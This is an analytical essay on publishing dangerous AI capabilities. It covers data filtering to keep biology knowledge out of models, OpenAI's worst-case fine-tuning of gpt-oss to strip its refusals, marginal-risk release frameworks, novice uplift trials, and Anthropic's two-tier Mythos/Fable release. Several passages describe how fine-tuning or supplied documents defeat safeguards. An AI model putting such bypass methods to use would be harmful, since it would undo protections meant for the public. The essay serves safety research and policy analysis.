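The physicist Leo Szilard had tried to delay publication when far more was at stake. In early 1939, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, he urged other physicists not to publish results that might help Nazi Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris published anyway, and Szilard could no longer keep the findings secret by withholding his own. In Rappert and Selgelid's collection, Forge (who dates the episode a year too early) says the French data were wrong and apparently did not interest the Nazi scientists, but he still calls the publication irresponsible.

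Voluntary secrecy is fragile because any one group can end it by publishing. If five groups each have a 20 percent chance of publishing, and decide independently, the chance that at least one will publish is about 67 percent. But secrecy sometimes works. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists relied on a faulty measurement of their own and turned to heavy water, which was scarce, though historians disagree about how much this held them back.

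### Taking part in the harm

Suppose five laboratories have the same dangerous method, and each publishes it because the others will. Each can truthfully say that its decision made no difference, yet together they could have prevented all the harm. The formula can't account for this because it treats the other laboratories' behavior as fixed.

In a well-known 1973 example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can have a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will do the work with more enthusiasm. Judged by results alone, George should accept. Williams objected that this reasoning ignores how closely a person's actions are tied to their convictions. On Forge's account of responsibility, George also has little excuse for accepting, because a scientist who foresees a risk of harmful use has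 to justify the work by its benefits, and a rival's willingness to do it is not a benefit.

Unlike the expected harm, a reason not to take part does not shrink as b and h rise. When both are 0.8, this reason supports the calculation, which already favors holding back by 500 lives. When b is 0.2 and h is 0.9, it conflicts with the calculation, because publishing would save 1,500 lives on average while giving an attacker a method they would probably have obtained anyway. A scientist who refuses to publish in that case accepts those deaths to avoid helping to arm the attacker. Some people will admire the refusal, but the patients who go without a vaccine would have good reason to object.

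## Models built without dangerous knowledge and whether a harmless variant exists

OpenAI would have had little reason to withhold GPT-2 if it could have made a harmless variant by removing whatever made the model useful to propagandists. Some abilities are very hard to separate into harmless and harmful parts, and a 2022 drug-design experiment is the clearest example.

### Medicines and poisons

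Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used AI to look for new medicines. Their model proposed molecules and scored each one, adding points for a predicted medical effect and subtracting them for predicted toxicity. For a conference on new technology and chemical and biological weapons, they reversed the toxicity part of the score, so that predicted toxicity added points. In under six hours, the model proposed 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. Some were known chemical weapons, although the training data had not included them.

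Nobody made or tested the molecules, so their toxicity was only a prediction, and turning a list of candidates into a weapon would take much more work. But the researchers had only changed how the model used predictions it was already making, without teaching it anything new about poisons.

To make the model safe, the company could have removed everything it had learned about toxicity, but the model could then not have told a medicine from a poison, which a drug company must do before it gives anything to a patient. Leaving out only the most notorious poisons would not have made the model much safer, since it produced some of them without having seen them.

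### Leaving out viruses

A harmless variant is more likely to exist when the good uses and the harmful ones depend on different data. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns which chains are likely in nature, much as GPT-2 learned which words are likely to come next. In 2024 EvolutionaryScale released a version of one such model, ESM3, that anyone could download. The company had left a large set of viral proteins out of that version's training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that this made the model much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but hardly any worse with other proteins.

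Evo 2 is a 2025 DNA model from the Arc Institute in California and its partners. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on 9.3 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA, from all the main branches of life. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) but kept viruses that infect bacteria. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the scientists also made sure the model would not give productive answers about the excluded pathogens.

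When Brixi and colleagues tested Evo 2 on mutated proteins from viruses that infect people, its scores did not correlate with how well the proteins worked in experiments. On human and bacterial proteins, it was competitive with the best protein models of its type. It could also help classify variants of unknown medical significance in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Excluding human viruses from the training data therefore makes little or no difference to a cancer researcher, but it makes the model almost useless to a virologist who studies them.

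Nobody trained a second Evo 2 with the missing viruses included, so there is no exact measure of how much the exclusion reduced the model's abilities. Maiwald and colleagues made this comparison with smaller protein models, training some on everything and others without viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they got better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models improved 99 percent as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36 percent as much on viral proteins. Most of the loss was in the family of viruses that includes HIV, and there was almost none in some other families, so a good average result can hide a family that the filter hardly affected. The study also suggests that such exclusions may not last, because modest further training could undo them.

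### Filtering what a language model reads

ESM3 and Evo 2 learn from databases in which most entries are labeled, so the viruses are fairly easy to find. A general-purpose language model learns from hundreds of millions of web pages, books and articles, and dangerous material may be anywhere in them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a filter could find enough of it to keep a model from learning about biological threats. The researchers were mainly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the British government's AI Security Institute.

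Their filter had two stages. The first checked every document against a list of terms such as "pathogen" and passed those with fewer than two of the terms, which were more than 90 percent of the total. In the second stage, a small AI model read the rest and estimated whether each was really about dangerous biology. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

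They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered and unfiltered text, and tested them with questions about facts that are close to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original multiple-choice test, where random guessing would score 25, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The models trained on filtered text did no better than chance on this version. The researchers found no real loss on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and general knowledge.

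#### Resistance to further training

Filtering is attractive mainly because its effect might survive the release of a model's weights, whereas users can remove trained refusals by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could consistently undo earlier safeguards for open models. Their filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats.

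Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous material. It did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, but it quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same training had no effect on what the filtered models knew about biological threats. This is an important advantage of filtering, because many people fine-tune models for innocent reasons and could disable a safeguard without noticing.

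But the researchers acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many. Someone with the equipment and skill to run a hundred steps can usually run thousands more. They think the greater obstacle may be finding good training material, since the makers of the test reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and evaluations. This is plausible, but the researchers say that nobody yet understands how the effort of collecting such material relates to the damage it could do. They chose not to publish the documents their filter removed.

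#### Information supplied to the model

Users can still give a model information that was filtered out of its training data. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer to a question. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore use information that its developer had removed from the training data. Circuit breaking helped because it made the model worse at using dangerous passages. However, none of the defenses, alone or combined, withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information.

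The researchers reply that a person could look the answer up with a search engine, without the model. That is true of a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the user is a beginner who has found twenty technical papers and cannot follow any of them. The model would then help by explaining how the papers fit together.

The experiment was also limited because its models were much weaker than commercial ones and its questions tested what the models knew, not whether they could guide someone through laboratory work. Earlier researchers had filtered toxic language out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything.

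### More exact ways to remove knowledge

A filter that removes whole documents also removes whatever else is in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while keeping knowledge of biology. Filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, with less damage to biology.

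The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable decline in other subjects. The token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, although a model that knows no medicine might be expected to have trouble recognizing them.

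However, medicine is an awkward stand-in for dangerous knowledge because most people want a model to know about it. The experiment shows that a developer can separate a subject from related ones, but not that a developer can separate the good and harmful uses of a single subject, as Urbina's company would have needed to do.

#### Removable parts

A developer can include dangerous documents in training but control which part of the model they affect. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method in which documents on an unwanted subject can change only a chosen set of the model's parameters. The developer also trains the model on everything else with those parameters switched off, so that it does not come to depend on them. After training, the developer sets them to zero, which removes the knowledge stored there.

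*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this to several subjects at once by giving each its own removable module. It starts from a version of Miller and Selgelid's dilemma in which a developer must either release a model with its dangerous capabilities or forfeit its benefits. With modules, one training run produces models with different combinations of subjects. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, the method removed knowledge roughly as well as filtering did. It did far better than filtering when only some of the training data had labels, which could be very useful in practice because nobody can label everything on the internet correctly.

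A developer could give everyone the version without virology and give virologists the complete one, but a thief could steal the complete model or a dishonest customer could share it. With filtering, no complete model exists unless the developer trains one separately.

#### Restricting the data itself

A data filter constrains only the developer who uses it. Another laboratory can collect the same viral sequences and train a model on all of them. Restricting the most dangerous data at its source would affect every developer, including those who would not filter it themselves.

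*The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary published in July 2026, cites Evo 2 as evidence that a model's capabilities depend on its training data. It warns that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model might gain from data held by companies or governments. Restricting data therefore has drawbacks as well as benefits, because data that outsiders cannot see may still be used to train a model.

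Restriction would probably work best for unpublished results, such as new measurements of how mutations change a virus's ability to spread. It can do little about sequences that have been in public databases for years, since people all over the world already have copies. It also requires a secure way to share the data with people who have a good reason to use it, which nobody had for the bird flu papers. One small precedent is that researchers have to apply for access to the biology documents behind the test in *Deep Ignorance*.

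### Whether a model can work out what is missing

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model achieves little if the model is capable enough to reconstruct it. Urbina's model did something like this when it generated chemical weapons that were not in its training data, and more recent models can reason at much greater length.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Researchers had usually used specialized biology models for this. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the model approached one target, a receptor on immune cells. The model first proposed how two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore which shapes and amino acids would support that fit.

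OpenAI and a protein company tested the designs in a laboratory. Each of 322 small proteins was meant to attach to one of five targets, and 35 (10.9 percent) did, with at least one success for each target. In another round, the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies and similar molecules, and about two-thirds of the new versions attached to their targets.

This weakens the case for relying on exclusions in specialized models. If a general-purpose model can do the same work, leaving viruses out of ESM3 or Evo 2 blocks only one way of doing it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* adds support, finding that an OpenAI model from June 2026 was very good at reproducing published biological AI tools when the company's biological content filters were turned off for the test.

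But neither result shows that a model can recover knowledge its developer removed. OpenAI did not test a model trained without biology. In the first round of laboratory tests, specialized models also supplied the amino acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. The success rate was still lower than the 19 percent that the makers of RFdiffusion, a specialized model, originally reported, though success rates are only roughly comparable when the targets differ.

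The effect of leaving out knowledge also depends on how easily a model can work it out. Whether two proteins fit together depends largely on physics and chemistry, which a model can reason about from general principles. The mutations that let a flu virus spread between ferrets depend on many details of the virus and the animal. Fouchier and Kawaoka knew as much about flu as almost anyone, but they still had to run experiments to identify these mutations. A model without their results would probably also struggle to deduce the mutations, though it could read the papers if someone supplied them.

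Some evidence suggests that filtering gets more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, because the unfiltered ones improved faster on the excluded subject, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same. However, the largest model in either study had only 3 billion parameters, and neither study tested long chains of reasoning. For now, it seems reasonable to trust filtering more with facts that people learned by experiment than with skills that a model can build from general knowledge.

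### Who bears the cost

The people who most need knowledge of dangerous viruses are mostly trying to stop them. Evo 2, which was built without this knowledge, does not help someone predict how a human virus will respond to a vaccine. Removing the knowledge will barely lower a general test score, because few of the questions are about virology, so a developer can truthfully report "no degradation" after removing most of what a small group of researchers wanted.

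Crude filters cause some of the loss of harmless knowledge. In the last phase of training for *Deep Ignorance*, filtering with the list of terms alone removed 9.36 percent of the documents. Adding the small AI model as a second check kept nearly half of those. A developer that uses only a list of terms may therefore discard a lot of ordinary biology, and better filters should reduce this loss.

Better filters cannot help when the useful fact and the dangerous fact are the same. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless knowledge in these fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures. One sample question from the test O'Brien and colleagues used is about the mutations found when H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Most members of the American biosecurity board wanted health officials to have this information, so a model that cannot answer the question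 is safer but less useful for surveillance.

*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes putting a special marker before each hazardous sentence during training. The model still learns the material, but it also learns which parts are hazardous, which helps the developer train it to refuse. Researchers lose less than they would if the material were removed. But the knowledge stays in the weights, so the method is less suited to a model that anyone can download and alter.

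How much researchers lose when a model is filtered depends on what else they can use. Since September 2026, OpenAI has offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, to eligible organizations around the world. For filtered models that stay on a company's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could let trusted users connect the model to a library of the missing material, since it can use information supplied to it. A virologist at a well-known institute might then lose very little, but one at a small clinic in a poor country might not count as eligible or trusted, and would have had more use for an open model.

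### Which capabilities can be separated

Whether a harmless variant exists depends mainly on whether the good use requires the same knowledge as the harmful one. Interpreting human genes does not require knowledge of viruses, so a model trained without data on viruses is close to a harmless variant for that purpose, at least while it stays on the developer's servers. If anyone can download the weights, the model is only partly a harmless variant, because someone may be able to train the knowledge back in.

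In virology, a model can be made only partly harmless. A developer can remove the facts most useful to an attacker and keep general biology, but some vaccine and surveillance work will suffer. For toxicity prediction, there seems to be no harmless variant that is still useful, because the good use is to recognize the same molecules that a poisoner would look for. A company can control who uses such a model, but it cannot remove the model's knowledge of poisons and still use it to design safe drugs.

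Skill at cyberattacks is probably closer to toxicity than to virology. OpenAI says the ability of Astra, one of its GPT-6 models, to find and exploit unknown software flaws is useful to defenders but is also a reason for stronger safeguards. On a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent. Both are general-purpose models, like Mythos Preview.

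A developer could filter out hacking manuals and collections of ready-made attacks, which might hinder a weak model. But if O'Brien and colleagues are right that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of the training documents, it is poorly suited to preventing hacking, a skill that grows out of programming in general. Removing enough code to prevent that skill would probably ruin the model's ability to program.

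Defenders need a model that can find flaws, but they also write attacks, to prove that a flaw is real or to test a client's systems with permission. A model that could find flaws but not exploit them would therefore be less useful to defenders, and it would still help attackers, because finding a flaw is much of the work of an attack. Filtering the training data also can't remove the most important information, since a model looking for flaws in a program usually receives the program's code when it is used.

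## OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025 and releases that cannot be recalled

A developer that cannot remove a dangerous skill from a model can still try to measure the danger before publishing it. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2025 with gpt-oss, its first language model with open weights since GPT-2. The planned release would refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloaded it could train it to stop refusing, so testing that version would show little about what someone misusing it could do.

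### Testing the worst case

OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss themselves, as a determined misuser might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker they had in mind as someone who has technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while largely preserving its abilities. They also tried to make it as good as possible at biology and, separately, at cyberattack. They did not release the retrained versions.

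OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the capability level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices enough additional help to create a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

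To answer the first question, the researchers compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Retraining hardly improved its hacking, because most of its failures came from problems that had little to do with security, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon on promising approaches. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field.

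For the second question, the researchers compared retrained gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four at biology, but often by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, it was about 3 to 5 points ahead of the DeepSeek model. The researchers had retrained only their own model, so the comparison probably exaggerated its lead. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model matched or came close to gpt-oss as it was before retraining. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. OpenAI published the weights in August, and the researchers say their findings contributed to the decision.

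This was a much better test than asking whether the published version refused. But it still depended on the researchers being at least as good at retraining as any future attacker, and they admit their training data was small and their tools simple. An attacker might also restore some of the biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The High level was also close, since in July OpenAI had begun treating another of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

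Another weakness of the comparison with o3 is that two models with the same scores can carry different risks. If the tests turned out to be wrong, OpenAI could tighten o3's safeguards or withdraw it, but it could do neither with gpt-oss.

### Six steps to marginal risk

OpenAI's second question is about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what would happen anyway. The usual method for assessing it comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who adapted it from computer security. It has six steps:

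1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk of this kind exists without open models.
3. Establish what defenses exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defenses.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two threats and got opposite results. They judged that open models added little risk when used to look for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for this for many years, and defenders used the same tools to find and repair the flaws. They found considerable marginal risk and no good defense when the models were used to make fake sexual images of people without their consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but open image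 models let people with no skill do this to a specific person on an ordinary laptop, and users could easily get around any safeguards.

The finding about software flaws shows why the sixth step matters. It depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. Both assumptions were reasonable in early 2024, but they are much weaker now that a reporter with no coding experience can find a critical flaw in six hours.

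Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their list and found six incomplete. This explained some of the disagreement about open models, since people had been answering different parts of the question. For example, a study that measures only what a model can tell a terrorist skips the second step, which is to check whether the same information is already on Wikipedia. The researchers note that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger.

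They also say that their method cannot determine whether a model should be released. It does not compare the added risk with the added benefit, measure what people lose if the developer withholds the model, or cover threats that nobody has thought of.

### How small steps add up

A series of releases can add a lot to the risk even if each one adds little. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and every developer accepts a release if it raises this chance by no more than 20 percent. Suppose also that each new open model raises it by the full 20 percent.

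| Open models released | Yearly chance of an attack, per 1,000 | Increase over the model before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 1.2 | 20% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 20% |
| 8 | 4.3 | 20% |
| 12 | 8.9 | 20% |

After twelve releases the chance is almost nine times what it was, although every developer kept to the rule. Few people would have approved a single release that raised it that much. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves, and recommend that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

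An absolute limit would stop the series: if it were 5 in 1,000, the ninth release would exceed it. But the ninth developer could fairly object that its model adds less than 0.9 to the total, while the first eight added 3.3 between them. Its restraint would also prevent very little if a rival were about to publish an equally capable model. Marginal risk correctly measures what one developer's choice changes, but it is a poor rule for all developers to follow, as it is for the five laboratories that each publish because the others will.

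The rule is weaker still when the same company publishes several models, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Measuring every model against the tools available on a fixed date would prevent this, though the date would need occasional revision because defenses also improve. Similarly, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese organizations Concordia AI and Z.AI, recommend that developers periodically review whether growing capabilities have changed the level at which release is acceptable. They also recommend that this level depend partly on how well society can withstand an attack.

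### What irreversibility adds

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards, so the developer has a reason to wait if it expects to learn something important soon.

In an invented example, publishing a model's weights would do 100 units of good over five years, with a 20 percent chance of also doing 400 units of harm over the same period. Both the good and the harm would accumulate at a steady rate. Six months of testing would show whether the model would do the harm.

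| Choice | If the model is safe (80%) | If it is dangerous (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, with no way to recall it | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Test for six months, then decide | 90 | 0 | 72 |
| Publish now, and recall it after six months if it is dangerous | 100 | −30 | 74 |

Publishing now does more good than harm on average, so a developer that considered only whether to publish today would go ahead. Waiting is much better, because it gives up 10 units of good to avoid a large loss. But if the developer could recall the model, publishing at once and continuing to watch would be slightly better than waiting. The case for waiting therefore depends on the release being permanent, and is much weaker for a model on the developer's own servers.

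It also depends on learning something. If the six months of testing revealed nothing, the developer would know no more than before and have less time left, and the average would fall from 20 to 18. Waiting to know more is therefore justified only if someone is doing the research. Delay can also do permanent harm, since some patients may die for lack of a better diagnosis before the weights are released.

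In August 2025, while OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, researchers were still testing how much language models help beginners, in a study with 153 participants at a Massachusetts laboratory.

### How much models help a novice

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The virus they worked with was harmless.

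The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The groups differed most in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without them. That difference was just short of statistical significance. People with the models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

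So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with the models and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

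In a computer-based experiment, by contrast, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested them on eight sets of questions and tasks related to biosecurity. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took the written tests, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience did the longer tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two earlier studies, an OpenAI study of GPT-4 with 100 people and an exercise by the research organization RAND, neither of which found a significant advantage over the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a larger experiment with 527 teams of non-experts, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

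#### Clumsy hands or bad advice

One possible reason a model helps so much at a desk and so little at a laboratory bench is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and have trouble putting into words. A model might contain everything in the textbooks and still be unable to teach someone to keep cells alive. Some of the trial's results fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single language model.

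A reanalysis from November 2026 suggests that the models also contributed to the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, used the participants' notebooks and conversations to examine the DNA task, which began with a choice that people could make entirely on a computer. It found that only 29 people with language models had used a combination and a method that could have worked. The original study had counted 56 of the 60 who requested materials as having asked for the right ones, but many had asked for several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 12 of the 56 finished the task, which made most seem to have failed at the lab work. With the new count, the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent instead of 21. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer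 make several of the mistakes.

If so, the reassuring result may not last. Beginners will still be clumsy, but model developers have already corrected some of the errors. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak also argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so security experts should not rely on inexperience to stop people. Any such trial is also limited in what it can show, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker would first have to set one up and obtain the materials without attracting attention.

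Even a large effect on beginners would not increase the danger proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. Doubling even a small chance of a pandemic would still add a great deal of expected harm.

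The trial mostly supports OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. Its participants could use o3, the model OpenAI had chosen as its standard of comparison, but it did not give them a virologist's skills. OpenAI could not have known this in August 2025, because Hong and colleagues published their results the following February. Waiting six months would have given OpenAI some evidence, which would probably have favored release.

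### The case for open weights

Open weights have scientific and political benefits. Some AI safety research requires access to a model's weights, because researchers need to examine and change what happens inside it. Scientists also need a model to stay available so that others can check their results, and companies regularly retire closed models. Kapoor and colleagues stress the political benefit. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may say and do for everyone who uses it, whereas people who can modify a model can make other choices. For example, a community whose language no large company cares about can train the model to speak it.

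Running a model on their own machines keeps users' records private and makes them less dependent on the model's developer. A team responding to a cyberattack, for example, does not need the developer to approve its requests. Open models also lower the cost of starting a business that competes with the largest developers, though Kapoor and colleagues doubt that these models will do much to reduce concentration among chipmakers.

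Because of benefits like these, the 2024 NTIA report advised the US government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to monitor the risks by collecting and evaluating evidence so that it could act if the danger grew. The advice treats restriction as the choice that needs justification, which is reasonable while the marginal risk is low. But monitoring works less well for open models than for most products, because a regulator that finds a dangerous model cannot recall it, as it could a toy, and can only try to stop the next one.

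Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that the benefits of open models could outweigh the harms even if the models were capable of helping amateurs make biological weapons. He accepted that such models might cause many deaths in expectation, but he thought access to capable models helps people study and reduce an even larger danger, that of humanity losing control of much more powerful AI.

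Suppose misuse of a released model would kill 20,000 people on average, and the research the release makes possible would lower the chance of a disaster that kills 8 billion people by 1 in 100,000. The research would then save 80,000 lives on average, more than the misuse would take. If it lowered the chance by only 1 in a million, it would save 8,000, and the release would be a mistake. Nobody can tell these two cases apart by measurement. Someone who already thinks the larger danger is serious, and that outside researchers will help avert it, has good reason to accept the argument. Others may point out that the same reasoning could excuse almost any harm if the disaster to be prevented is large enough. They may also ask whether vetted researchers could do most of this research without a public release.

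### The case for tiers

A few days before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) recommended in *Beyond the Binary* that developers open a model only as far as they can demonstrate that it is safe. Most models could remain fully open. For the most capable ones, developers would let only verified researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data, or provide a protected environment where researchers could experiment without copying the weights. Some future models might not be safe to open at all.

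The strongest argument for tiers is that the present arrangement is uneven. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure danger, but the example shows that one company's caution achieves little if another company need not share it. Licenses do not solve this problem. Meta prohibited military uses of its open models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Özcan and colleagues also warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety, because capabilities are advancing quickly and waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake.

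Tiers that let people download the weights are vulnerable to leaks. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had leaked them. A developer that lets verified users download weights can therefore expect the weights to become public eventually, unless it trusts every user to keep the file secure. The protected environment is safer, but it gives up the privacy and independence that many people want from open weights.

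Tse and colleagues at Z.AI accept much of the case for caution, even though the company makes the GLM series of open models. They argue that developers should judge an open model by the most a skilled attacker could get it to do, and should treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This order let the company keep the option of stopping the release for as long as possible.

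### Open models in late 2026

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two leading open models of mid-2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyberattack as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models was six to ten months. The Decoder notes that these open models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily get around their safeguards.

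The gap is wider on some harder tasks. British and American government evaluators jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 known flaws in a part of Google's Chrome browser. According to The Decoder, it did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. It could not carry out the most difficult kinds of attack, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping with the rest.

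According to The Decoder, AISI warns that defenders have less time to prepare for new types of attack as open models catch up. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, software companies have about that long to fix the flaws a new closed model can find before attackers can find them with an open model.

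## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable in 2026 and one model released on two sets of terms

Anthropic has tried to give software companies more time to fix flaws in their products. In April 2026 it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and let selected defenders use it first. By November it was selling a stronger model to everyone as Claude Fable 5.2. It supplied the same model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.2, to organizations that applied and passed its checks.

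### From a withheld model to a pair

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found a flaw, unnoticed for 27 years, that could crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to less careful developers. It gave access to large organizations such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

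On June 2 Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the project. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now robust enough.

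Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, which went to Glasswing's members with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic explained at the launch that when a classifier detected a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was told. On tests of skills such as writing exploits (working attacks on a flaw), Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 was answering in its place.

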